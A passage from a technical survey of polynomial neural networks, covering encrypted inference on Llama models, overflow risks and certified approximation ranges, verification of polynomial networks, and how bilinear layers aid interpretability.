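*MOAI* points out that replacing softmax or layer normalisation means retraining the model, which makes the method harder to apply to other transformers. Copying avoids this, but the polynomials then have to reproduce the original softmax. Fan and colleagues and Park and colleagues both use an algorithm that Cho and colleagues published in 2024, based on the identity

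softmax(2*x*)_i = softmax(*x*)_i² / Σ_j softmax(*x*)_j²

Softmax is easy to compute when the scores are close together, because the exponential then only has to cover a short interval. The identity gets from there to the real scores by doubling:

1. Subtract a fixed constant that is at least as large as any score expected in that layer.
2. Divide the results by 2^*k* and apply a polynomial for the exponential.
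3. Square the values and divide them by the sum of the squares. Do this *k* times.

For scores of 4, 2 and 0, with 4 as the constant and *k* = 2, subtracting the constant and dividing by 4 gives 0, −0.5 and −1. Their exponentials are 1, 0.607 and 0.368. The first round turns these into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the second gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which is the softmax of the original scores.

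In practice the server multiplies by an inverse square root before squaring, instead of dividing afterwards. The inverse square root takes a high-degree polynomial, but the server evaluates it only once per row of scores in each round. Park and colleagues used degree 15 for the exponential and degree 128 for the inverse square root. Measuring the ranges that occur in Llama let them use *k* = 2, which reduced the levels used on the main path from 13 to 8. Fan and colleagues also used *k* = 2 in most layers, but five of the 32 needed three to five rounds.

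### Reducing the largest values

Park and colleagues reduced Llama's extreme values without retraining, by adapting two methods that other researchers had developed for ordinary language models.

The most extreme values appear when the model first processes certain special tokens, called attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. Park and colleagues put a short fixed prefix of such tokens before every input, so that the extreme values occur there. The prefix is the same for every user and contains nothing secret, so the server can process it in advance without encryption. For the remaining tokens, the largest input to a normalisation layer fell from 2,244 to 7.65, and the largest input to SiLU fell from 23 to 10.8. The largest input to softmax fell only from 39.2 to 32.8.

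The prefix doesn't help with coordinates that are large for most tokens, so Park and colleagues also rotate the vectors. One rotation, for example, turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but a maximum half as large. They fold the rotation and its inverse into the weight matrices, so the model's output stays the same and the server does no extra computation. The largest value at the output of the feed-forward layers fell from 311 to 12.1 with the prefix alone, 14.9 with rotations alone, and 1.92 with both.

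### Llama-3-8B with polynomials

Themis, the system Fan and colleagues built for Llama-3-8B, uses a version of the model with the rotations merged into the weights. To choose the approximation ranges, they ran this model on sample text, recorded the smallest and largest input to each nonlinear function in every layer, and widened each range by a factor of 1.2. Typical large values were about the same on Wikipedia articles and general web text, although some layers differed.

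Fan and colleagues next had to decide how accurate the polynomials should be. Park and colleagues had used a maximum error of 2⁻¹² throughout, and Fan and colleagues looked for looser limits. Fitting new polynomials and testing the whole model for each candidate limit would have been slow, so they kept the exact functions and added random errors up to that limit. They accepted a limit if perplexity rose by no more than 0.001. This allowed errors 82 times larger for SiLU, 40 times larger for normalisation and 13 times larger for the exponential. They left the inverse square roots in softmax at 2⁻¹². The following table gives the resulting degrees per layer, averaged over the 32 layers.

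| Operation | Error limit of 2⁻¹² | Looser limits |
|---|---|---|
| First normalisation | 251 | 249 |
| Second normalisation | 214 | 211 |
| SiLU | 64 | 23 |
| Exponential in softmax | 17 | 9 |
| Inverse square roots in softmax, all rounds together | 218 | 218 |

With the looser limits, inverse square roots account for about 95% of the total. They take little time because each one covers a whole token or a whole row of scores, while the server computes SiLU for 14,336 values per token. But normalisation is a bigger problem than the activation for a designer who wants low degrees to make a model readable.

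Fan and colleagues then measured perplexity with the finished polynomials, without encryption, on eight 128-token passages. It rose from 12.67 to 12.79, about 1%. The test with random errors had suggested an increase of at most 0.001, so it underestimated the increase by a factor of more than 100.

One possible reason is that independent random errors partly cancel, while a polynomial makes the same error whenever it receives the same input. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the polynomials fitted to the strict limit of 2⁻¹² also gave 12.79. The main cause is more likely something both versions share, such as the inverse square roots in softmax or inputs outside the calibrated ranges. The test covered only 1,016 predicted tokens, so the size of the loss is also uncertain.

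All of Park and colleagues' perplexity figures come from simulated errors. With errors of 2⁻¹², perplexity stayed at 5.49 for Llama-2-7B and 6.13 for Llama-3-8B, exactly as in the original models. Those figures show how much noise the models tolerate, and Fan and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat them as the perplexity of a polynomial copy. (The baseline for Llama-3-8B is 6.13 in one paper and 12.67 in the other, probably because Fan and colleagues' short passages give the model little context.)

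Fan and colleagues report no perplexity for the encrypted model, but they ran one 128-token input under encryption three times, and each run produced the expected next token.

### A closer look at gated activations

Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *SPA*, tested activations separately from everything else. Their method uses a symmetry that GELU and SiLU share. Both have the form *A*(*x*) = *x*·*g*(*x*), where *g*(−*x*) = 1 − *g*(*x*), and it follows that *A*(*x*) − *A*(−*x*) = *x*. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.762 and SiLU(−2) is −0.238, and the difference is 2. The activation is therefore *x*/2 plus a remainder that is the same for *x* and −*x*, just as ReLU is *x*/2 plus |*x*|/2. Only the remainder needs approximating, and a polynomial in *x*² is enough:

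*A*(*x*) ≈ *x*/2 + *q*(*x*²)

This reduces the number of coefficients and multiplications, but not the degree needed for a given accuracy. To keep the error of GELU below 0.001, Li and colleagues used degree 22 on [−5, 5] and degree 62 on [−20, 20]. On the narrower interval, their encrypted GELU took less than a third as long as *MOAI*'s.

They then put the polynomials into two trained models, Gemma-4-E2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and left the weights, attention and normalisation unchanged. Across four multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy changed by −0.04 points for Gemma and +0.09 for Llama. Gemma's perplexity rose by about 0.2%. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that the accuracy of the SiLU approximation made little difference, and it suggests that activations are the easy part of copying a language model.

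Multiple-choice tests can also fail to detect a drop in model quality. With *MOAI*'s polynomials, Gemma's accuracy on these tests was slightly higher than the original model's, but its perplexity was 2.9% higher on Wikipedia text and 2.5% higher on web text.

### What the running time measures

Themis takes 366.4 seconds for 128 tokens on one H100, mostly because of encryption rather than polynomials. In THOR, the older system used as the baseline, matrix multiplications took 75.6% of a layer's time. THOR needed 1,651.9 seconds for the same model and input on the same hardware, 4.5 times as long as Themis.

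Themis is faster mainly because it arranges the numbers differently inside the ciphertexts. This lets the server prepare a set of weights once and reuse it, which reduced the preparation time in one layer from 30.3 seconds to 1.1 seconds. A better arrangement changes the running time a great deal without simplifying the function the network computes, so slowness under encryption is a poor measure of the drawbacks of restricting a network to polynomials.

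Running times from different systems are also hard to compare. Park and colleagues report 85 seconds for Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, but they encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens and calculated the total by multiplying the time for one layer by 32.

To generate text under encryption without the client's help, the server also has to choose each token and look up its vector while both remain encrypted. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a polynomial can't make this choice exactly. The result is a mixture of the chosen token's vector and those of its neighbours in the vocabulary list, which are usually unrelated words. The errors accumulate, and in one example the output degenerated into repetitions of "MS". The paper's remedy is to reorder the vocabulary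 so that neighbours have similar meanings. A readable model that runs without encryption doesn't have this problem, because ordinary software can choose the token.

### What copies and retrained models test

The perplexity of the Llama-3-8B copy is only about 1% worse than the original's. But like the copied image classifiers, it imitates a complicated function, so we can't tell from it whether a simpler function would work as well.

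The clearest evidence from retrained models comes from Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues. Replacing softmax in their language models raised perplexity by only 0.09, which suggests that language models at that scale don't need softmax in particular.

However, none of these retrained language models is a low-degree network. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues still approximated layer normalisation, and they used Lee and colleagues' high-degree compositions for ReLU. PowerSoftmax needs a division. Xie and colleagues' vision transformers come closer because they use cubic activations, but they classify images and are not language models.

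Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues tried low-degree attention by training with *x*² in place of softmax, and found it unstable. The instability may reflect the training method more than a limit on what such a model could learn. Deep quadratic image classifiers were also unstable until researchers found ways to keep their values in range.

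## Inputs that leave the expected range

The training methods described so far keep values in range for the inputs that researchers train and test on. A deployed network also receives other inputs, and its average test accuracy is a poor guide to how it handles them. These inputs can cause unusually large errors in a polynomial network. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) points out that a fitted polynomial can differ from its target function by any amount outside the design interval.

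The possible damage depends heavily on the degree. Take a polynomial that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1]. At an input of 1.1, its value can reach 1.42 if the degree is 2, 3.03 if it is 4, and about 4 × 10²² if it is 119, a degree that Kern and colleagues use in several of their copies. (These are the values of the Chebyshev polynomials, which grow faster outside the interval than any others with the same bound.)

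### How designers set the ranges

*Orion* (2023), a framework for running neural networks under HE, automates the usual procedure by passing the whole training set through the network and scaling each layer according to the values that occur. Designers of earlier systems tracked the largest values by hand. Most designers then add a margin, such as the factor of 1.2 that Fan and colleagues use for Llama.

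A range that suits one model can be much too narrow for another. NEXUS, an earlier system for encrypted transformers, supports GELU inputs between −8 and 8. *MOAI* reports GELU inputs between −20 and 10 in BERT-base, a standard language model. At −20, the NEXUS polynomial gives an enormous value.

A new image can push a neuron outside limits set from sample images, even when it comes from the same source. If a designer sets a neuron's upper limit from *n* images, each of the *n* + 1 images is equally likely to produce the highest value, so the new one exceeds the limit with probability 1/(*n* + 1). With MNIST's 60,000 training images, that probability is negligible. But a network with 1,024 neurons has 2,048 upper and lower limits, and the chance of going outside at least one of them could be as high as 3.4%. These excesses are usually slight, so adding a margin to the limits would cover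 most of them. If the new image comes from a different source, the calculation no longer applies and no margin is certain to be enough.

Tests under encryption are too slow to find rare failures. *Orion* compared encrypted and unencrypted outputs on 100 Tiny-ImageNet images and on one image for each ImageNet network. Even if none of 100 images fails, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

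### Searching for overflows

Kern and colleagues searched for overflow events, which they define as cases where the input to an activation falls outside its polynomial's interval. They tested copies of GELU networks that used sampled ranges and a separate polynomial for each neuron.

The search starts from an ordinary input and makes small changes to it, such as a slight rotation. It uses gradients to find the changes that push the internal values furthest from the middle of their ranges. The polynomial copy's gradients are unstable, so Kern and colleagues used gradients from the original network, whose internal values are almost the same as the copy's until one of them leaves its range.

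| Network | Ranges from | Tested on | Largest changes allowed | Overflows, unchanged inputs | Overflows after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, 96 neurons | Half of the HELOC loan records | The other half | 15% of each feature's range | 0% | 0.05% |
| Digits, 1,024 neurons | MNIST | USPS | 23° rotation, 20% shift, noise of 5/255 | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| Photographs, about 1,700 neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 17° rotation, noise of 15/255 | 0% | 0.10% |
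| Photographs, about 3,100 neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 17° rotation, noise of 15/255 | 0% | 46.70% |

USPS is another collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. Noise of 15/255 changes a pixel's brightness by at most 6% of the full scale, and the altered pictures still look realistic.

The 5.18% on USPS is the most worrying figure for ordinary use, because it involved no search. Somebody who sent digits from a different source would have triggered these overflows by accident. The 46.70% came from a deliberate search, and the same network had no overflows on the unchanged photographs. A test without overflows is therefore poor evidence of safety. The smaller CIFAR-10 network also had none on the unchanged photographs, but it withstood the search almost entirely.

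Kern and colleagues conclude that the larger network's accuracy on the altered photographs can be at most 53.3%, assuming that every overflow ruins the output. This assumption is plausible under CKKS, where a number that exceeds half the modulus wraps around and the result decrypts to nonsense. They ran a subset of the MNIST overflows under encryption, and all of them caused arithmetic errors. Ordinary floating-point numbers don't wrap around like this, so without encryption a value slightly out of range might leave the predicted class unchanged. In an unencrypted copy of the network, the search could therefore have corrupted at most 46.70% of the predictions.

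Encryption also hides the failure, because the server always returns some result and nobody can notice a problem until the client decrypts it. Without encryption, ordinary software could compare every value with its range and, if one falls outside, reject the input or pass it to another model. A polynomial network can't perform these comparisons itself, but they take little compute and would catch every overflow.

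### Ranges with a proof

Kern and colleagues' remedy is to replace the sampled ranges with proven ones. Their method works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Compute an interval for each neuron that contains its value for every possible input to the network. Existing verification software can do this for standard activations.
2. Use the Remez algorithm to fit a polynomial on that interval, and prove a limit ε on its error.
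3. For the purposes of the next layer, treat the polynomial as the exact activation plus an unknown error between −ε and ε.
4. Compute the next layer's intervals with these errors included, and continue.

If the intervals are correct for one layer, the polynomials there stay within their error limits, which makes the intervals for the next layer correct too. By induction, no input can cause an overflow. A further calculation limits how far any output of the copy can be from the original's by tracking the difference between the two through the network.

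Proven intervals are wider than sampled ones, so polynomials fitted over them are less accurate. Kern and colleagues compensate by training the original networks with a penalty on large weights and by fitting every neuron separately. Compared with one polynomial per layer, separate fitting reduced the guaranteed error at least 18-fold on a digit classifier and reduced errors at least 4.7-fold on a network that predicts the remaining life of equipment. Under CKKS the additional polynomials require no extra computation, since each slot can have its own coefficients. But somebody trying to understand the network has to deal with thousands of different high-degree functions instead of one.

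The certified copies had no overflows in any of the tests. Certification lowered accuracy by 2.15 points for the larger CIFAR-10 network and by at most 0.04 points for the other three. The guaranteed limits on how much any output could change varied widely.

| Network | Neurons | Degree | Limit with ReLU | Limit with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 96 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.000004 |
| Digits, six hidden layers | 1,536 | 119 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
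| Photographs, smaller | about 1,700 | 119 | 102.47 | 26.98 |
| Photographs, smaller | about 1,700 | 247 | 49.08 | 0.93 |
| Photographs, larger | about 3,100 | 247 | 111.40 | 18.64 |
| Remaining life, larger | 10,300 | 119 | 68.99 | 9.28 |

A classifier's copy is certain to choose the same class as the original if the highest score leads the next by more than twice the error limit. For the smaller photograph network with GELU at degree 247, the lead must exceed 1.86. This guarantee is useful because the network's scores run from about −14 to 17. The larger network would need a lead of more than 37, which exceeds the whole range of its scores.

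GELU has lower limits because its approximation error falls faster than ReLU's as the degree rises. For a function that is analytic inside an ellipse around the interval, Kern and colleagues use a standard bound on the error of a Chebyshev approximation of degree *n*:

error ≤ 4*M*ρ⁻ⁿ / (ρ − 1)

Here ρ measures the size of the ellipse, and *M* is the function's largest absolute value on it. GELU is analytic everywhere, so the ellipse can be any size, and the error eventually falls faster than ρ⁻ⁿ for any fixed ρ. The output error of a fixed network is at most a weighted sum of its activation errors, so as the degree rises, a GELU network's guaranteed errors must eventually become smaller than a ReLU network's. The results for the smaller photograph network fit this well, since roughly doubling the degree halved the ReLU limit and divided the GELU limit by 29.

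The method's main weakness is scaling to large networks. Every layer makes the intervals somewhat looser, and Kern and colleagues expect loose bounds for networks as deep as modern image classifiers. The largest network they certified has 10,300 neurons in total, fewer than the 14,336 SiLU values that Llama-3-8B computes for each token in a single layer.

An earlier method had the same difficulty. *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Manino, Magri and colleagues, set the approximation errors in a digit classifier so that no output could change by more than 0.01. The guarantee covered only small neighbourhoods around 1,000 training images. In simulations on those images, the largest error was between 38 and about 2,000 times smaller than the limit, which means that much of the polynomial degree protected against cases that never occurred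 in the simulations.

Domain extension is a cheaper remedy, but it offers less protection. It applies an extra polynomial before the activation to pull large inputs back into range. A cubic of the kind that *MOAI* describes, for a range of [−1, 1], is

*B*(*x*) = *x* − 4*x*³/27

The polynomial x − (4/27)x³ roughly clips inputs just outside the expected range, turning 1.5 into 1 and 2 into 0.81. But it turns 4 into −5.5 and 10 into −138. Repeating the step extends the range but adds depth, and no non-constant polynomial can clip every input.

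### Does polynomial form make proofs easier?

Kern and colleagues' method relies on the original network because standard verifiers can't readily handle high-degree polynomials. GELU and ReLU are easier to bound, since they never grow faster than their input. A low-degree network trained from scratch has no closely matching standard network, so its designer would have to analyse the polynomials directly.

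Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, built the first verifier that does this. It tries to prove that no small change to an image can alter the predicted class. For each rival class, it looks for the smallest lead *g*(*z*) that the correct class can have, where each pixel *z*_i may vary between *l*_i and *u*_i. This is difficult because *g* can have many local minima, so the verifier adds a term:

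*g*(*z*) + α·Σ (*z*_i − *l*_i)(*z*_i − *u*_i)

The added term is never positive inside the permitted region, so the new function never exceeds *g*. If α is large enough, the new function is also convex, and gradient descent can find its minimum. A positive minimum proves that no input in the region is assigned to the rival class. Otherwise the verifier splits the region in two and tries again, unless it has already found a change that alters the class.

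For example, let *g*(*z*) = 1 − *z*² on [−½, ½]. With α = 1, the added term is *z*² − ¼, so the sum is ¾ everywhere, which is the minimum of *g* on that interval.

Polynomial form makes α easier to choose, because α depends on second derivatives, which are also polynomials and easy to write down. But it makes simpler methods fail. Interval arithmetic, which many verifiers use for quick bounds, treats the factors in a product as unrelated. For *z*(1 − *z*) on [0, 1] it gives a range of 0 to 1, although the true maximum is ¼, and further multiplications magnify such errors. Interval arithmetic could not verify a single image for any of the networks tested, while the convex method did much better.

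| Dataset | Total degree | Accuracy | Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 98.6% | 0.026 | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 63.5% | 1/255 | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 63.5% | 2/255 | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6% | 1/255 | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6% | 2/255 | 16.5% | 30.5% |

The upper limit is the share of images for which an attack found no successful change, so the last two columns would be equal if the verifier settled every case. At 2/255, the gap between these columns grows from 2.1 points for total degree 2 to 14 points for total degree 4. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale to high degrees. A network with 17 successive quadratic activations has a total degree of up to 131,072.

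A theoretical result helps explain why depth is so costly. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, measure robustness as the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For a polynomial network, the candidates for that nearest point are solutions of polynomial equations, and the authors count them, including the complex solutions that an exact solver has to track. With *n* inputs, *s* hidden layers at least as wide as the input, and typical weights, the number for each pair of classes is

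*D*·(1 + (*D* − 1) + (*D* − 1)² + … + (*D* − 1)^(*n*−1)), where *D* = *d*^*s*

and *d* is the degree of each activation. For three inputs and squaring, this gives 6 candidates with one hidden layer, 52 with two and 456 with three. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it gives 1,568 with one layer and about 10³⁷⁴ with two. Narrower layers reduce the count, and an approximate method doesn't need to find every solution. For exact proofs, however, the benefit of polynomial form is largely confined to a single quadratic layer. In deeper networks, polynomials make guarantees more necessary without making them easier to obtain.

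### Overflow and ordinary mistakes

Standard networks also make mistakes on unfamiliar data. A digit classifier trained on MNIST will probably misread some USPS digits whatever its activations are. Running the same input through the polynomial copy and the original separates the two problems. If both make the same mistake, the network has generalised badly, and better polynomials won't help. If only the copy fails, the approximation is at fault. The 46.70% figure measures departures from the range, not how many of those photographs the original would also have misclassified. Certified ranges fix only the approximation, by guaranteeing that the copy stays close to the original, even where the original is wrong.

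Low-degree networks trained from scratch have no original to compare them with, so the two problems are harder to tell apart. They overshoot less in any single layer, as the figures for an input of 1.1 show, but the overshoot can still grow across many layers. The quadratic and degree-4 image classifiers of Chielle and colleagues and Diaa and colleagues are still vulnerable because they normalise with constants stored during training. Kern and colleagues searched only high-degree copies, so their 46.70% does not estimate how often these classifiers would fail.

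A bilinear network that keeps exact normalisation is much better protected. RMSNorm divides a vector of *n* numbers by the root of their mean square, so the squares of the results always add up to *n* (apart from learned scaling factors and a small constant that prevents division by zero). Multiplying the vector by a million therefore barely changes the result. If a bilinear layer then computes (*w*·*x*)(*v*·*x*), the absolute value of its output can't exceed ‖*w*‖·‖*v*‖·*n*, whatever the original input was. Skip connections add these bounded outputs to a running total, so the total can't grow faster than exponentially, as it does with repeated squaring. The bilinear layer also has no approximation range to leave, because it doesn't approximate another function.

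This protection requires exact normalisation. Fan and colleagues approximate the inverse square root in RMSNorm on a calibrated interval, so in their encrypted Llama, values can leave that interval at the normalisation step, which is meant to keep them in range. Xie and colleagues' PolyNorm adjusts to each image but amplifies the excess once the variance passes seven times its usual value. Without encryption, a designer can keep the division and the square root, which leaves each bilinear layer polynomial, though not the network as a whole.

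## What makes a polynomial network readable

It is hard to say what a weight in an ordinary neural network does, because its effect depends on which neurons the input activates. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, suggested bilinear layers as a way around this problem. A bilinear layer applies the same quadratic formula to every input, and linear algebra can break that formula into simpler parts. Researchers have since tried this approach on image classifiers and small language models. It works well for a single layer, but stacked layers are much harder to understand.

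### From weights to patterns

A bilinear layer computes

*y* = *D*((*Lx*) ⊙ (*Rx*))

*L* and *R* are weight matrices that act on the same input *x*, ⊙ multiplies their results element by element, and *D* combines the products into outputs. Written out for output *k*, this is

*y*_k = Σ_ij *T*_kij·*x*_i·*x*_j, where *T*_kij = Σ_h *D*_kh·*L*_hi·*R*_hj

*T* is a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices. *T*_kij is the weight of the product of inputs *i* and *j* in output *k*. Appending a constant 1 to the input adds linear terms.

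Pearce and colleagues analyse the tensor in three steps:

1. Choose an output direction, such as the score for one class or the difference between two scores. The matching combination of slices of *T* is a square matrix *Q*, and the chosen output equals *x*ᵀ*Qx*.
2. Replace *Q*_ij and *Q*_ji with their average. The matrix becomes symmetric and the output stays the same, because *x*_i·*x*_j equals *x*_j·*x*_i.
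3. Compute the eigenvectors *v*_i and eigenvalues λ_i of the symmetric matrix. The output is then Σ λ_i(*v*_i·*x*)².

Each eigenvector is a pattern of inputs. The squared term measures how strongly the input matches the pattern, and the eigenvalue determines how far a match raises or lowers the output. The patterns have no cross terms between them, so a person can study them one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalues.

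Here is a layer with two inputs, small enough to work out by hand:

*y* = *x*₁(*x*₁ + 4*x*₂) + *x*₂·*x*₂

The rows of *L* are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rows of *R* are (1, 4) and (0, 1), and *D* adds the two products. The matrix *Q* has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1). Averaging the 4 and the 0 gives a symmetric matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so these are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 3 and −1. After scaling both eigenvectors to length 1, the output is

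*y* = (3/2)(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − (1/2)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

The layer's output is therefore positive when its inputs are equal and negative when they are opposites. An input of (1, 1) gives 6, and (1, −1) gives −2. This would be hard to see from the original weights.

An input of (−1, −1) also gives 6. Without a constant in the input, a single bilinear layer can't tell *x* from −*x*, which sometimes matters. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained such layers to find the second-largest of four numbers. The layers were over 90% accurate on three kinds of data that were not symmetric about zero, but at most about 50% accurate on six kinds that were.

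### Why the same method fails for ReLU

Consider two ReLU neurons that share an output:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

If both neurons are active, this equals 2*x*₁. If only one is active, it equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ or *x*₁ − *x*₂, and if neither is, it equals 0. Each formula is simple, but the input determines which one applies. A layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons typically has 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) possible combinations of active neurons, each with its own linear formula.

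Sharkey writes ReLU and bilinear layers both as *m*(*x*) ⊙ (*Wx*), where *m*(*x*) modifies the result of a linear map. In a ReLU layer, *m*(*x*) is a list of zeros and ones, and in general the only way to find it is to run the layer. In a bilinear layer, *m*(*x*) is *Lx*, another linear map. This difference affects how features combine. Features are directions in a layer's values that stand for something, such as a curved stroke or a negative word. If the input of a bilinear layer contains three features, the output is a sum of six terms, one for each feature and one for each pair. In a ReLU layer, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once.

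Standard language models have an almost exact linear description for any single input. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* computes one that reproduces the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. But each input needs its own description, so each description explains only one response. The tensor of a bilinear layer is the same for all inputs, and according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), no such tensor exists once the layer contains a nonlinear activation. The gated layers in most deployed language models contain one.

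### Reading image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a single bilinear layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They computed the eigenvectors for each class and displayed them as images. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly correspond to strokes that a 5 shouldn't have. For trousers, the most important pattern includes the gap between the legs.

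Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also fairly stable across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

Training affected how readable the patterns were. Without regularisation, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images produced patterns that looked much more like digits. So the bilinear form makes it possible to extract the patterns, but doesn't ensure that a person can interpret them.

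Good-looking pictures can be misleading, so Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer. A network had to answer "true" if an image closely resembled either a particular image of a handwritten 1 or its negative. Two other researchers had worked out what an ordinary network did on this task, but only by combining several methods with knowledge of the training data. In the bilinear network, one eigenvalue was far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector showed the target image. This result is impressive, but the task suits the method unusually well, because a squared match is high for both a pattern and its negative, which is almost the rule the network had to learn.

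Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to attack the digit classifier with adversarial masks, which are fixed patterns that cause mistakes when added to an image. They calculated the masks from the weights, without running the network. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 could also activate overlapping patterns for other digits. They therefore took the ten largest positive eigenvectors and used a pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse) to find a mask that matches one of them and none of the others. The masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and pushed predictions towards the intended digit. In a network without regularisation, a mask worked even when it covered only edge pixels that fewer than 1% of images use. The attacks show that the patterns influence the network's decisions, which the pictures alone couldn't prove.

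A bilinear layer isn't necessary for such attacks. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) fitted linear and quadratic functions to an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer. On MNIST-like data, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing four directions of the linear fit from the test images cut the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%. Removing ten, out of 784 input dimensions, brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. Even a standard network behaves much like a quadratic on data as simple as MNIST, so success there is weak evidence that bilinear layers will help with harder tasks.

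### Circuits in small language models

In a digit classifier, the class scores are obvious output directions to examine, but in a language model, a researcher first has to find meaningful directions. Pearce and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break down a layer's values into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

They applied these to a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters that they had trained on simple children's stories. One output feature becomes active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. Its largest interactions pair a feature that predicts negative words with a feature for negation, and neither has much effect without the other. If the story so far makes "bad" likely, a "not" shifts the prediction towards words like "good".

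The eigenvalues show the same thing. A product of two inputs can be rewritten as

*x*₁*x*₂ = ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²)/4

so multiplication produces a positive and a negative eigenvalue of equal size. The negation feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The corresponding two eigenvectors predicted how active the feature was with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for strong activations. This is a good account of the circuit but not a complete one, and Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the example.

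They also tested many features in this model and in two others, with 162 and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, two eigenvectors usually predicted its strength with a correlation above 0.75. But the correlations depend on how long the researchers train the autoencoder. With 16 times as much training, the average correlation for one layer rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two autoencoders of similar quality can therefore give very different impressions of how simple a layer is.

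Autoencoders also need training data, so the analysis no longer relies on the weights alone, and a feature that never occurs in the data may go unnoticed. This is a serious limitation for safety, where rare behaviour is often the main concern. The eigenvectors describe only one feed-forward layer, and the rest of the transformer, including its attention and normalisation, is standard.

### How quickly the terms multiply

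A stack of bilinear layers is still a polynomial, so in principle somebody could write out the whole network and read the coefficients. A polynomial of total degree *d* in *n* inputs has up to (*n* + *d*)!/(*n*!·*d*!) terms. For a 784-pixel image, this gives:

| Bilinear layers | Total degree | Possible terms per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 308,505 |
| 2 | 4 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 8 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ |

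A person reading one term per second would need three and a half days for one layer and about 500 years for two.

Writing out a trained standard network as a polynomial runs into the same problem. In *NN2Poly*, Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021) replaced each activation with a Taylor polynomial and used combinatorics to calculate the coefficients of the whole network. They had to constrain the network during training to keep the calculation manageable. They applied the method to tabular data, which has far fewer inputs than images.

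Fortunately, nobody needs to write out the terms to calculate with them. Two bilinear layers with 784 inputs, 256 hidden values and ten outputs need only around 600,000 weights, and these determine all the coefficients. Many calculations can use the weights directly. Suppose we want to know how similar two products are, (*a*·*x*)(*b*·*x*) and (*c*·*x*)(*d*·*x*), where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are lists of 784 weights. Each product has a symmetric matrix with 614,656 entries. Multiplying matching entries and adding up the results gives exactly

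½[(*a*·*c*)(*b*·*d*) + (*a*·*d*)(*b*·*c*)]

which takes four short calculations instead of 614,656 multiplications. For stacked layers, software first makes a table of such overlaps between the two networks' first layers. It then uses the table in place of ordinary dot products in the next layer, and so on. The work grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of terms explodes.

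### A three-layer network for house numbers

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, used this approach on a network with three bilinear layers and 256 hidden dimensions. They trained it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that is considerably harder than MNIST. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Starting from the input, rewrite each layer so that its outputs are orthonormal (at right angles and of unit length), and move whatever remains into the next layer. The network's function doesn't change.
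2. Working back from the output, calculate how much each hidden direction contributes to the polynomial of the whole network.
3. Remove the least important directions.

About 70% of the dimensions could be removed without a loss of accuracy. Dooms and colleagues found 83 to 229 effective dimensions per layer when they analysed each layer separately. Taking the whole network into account reduced this to 2 to 13, because most of what looked complicated in a single layer had little effect on the output.

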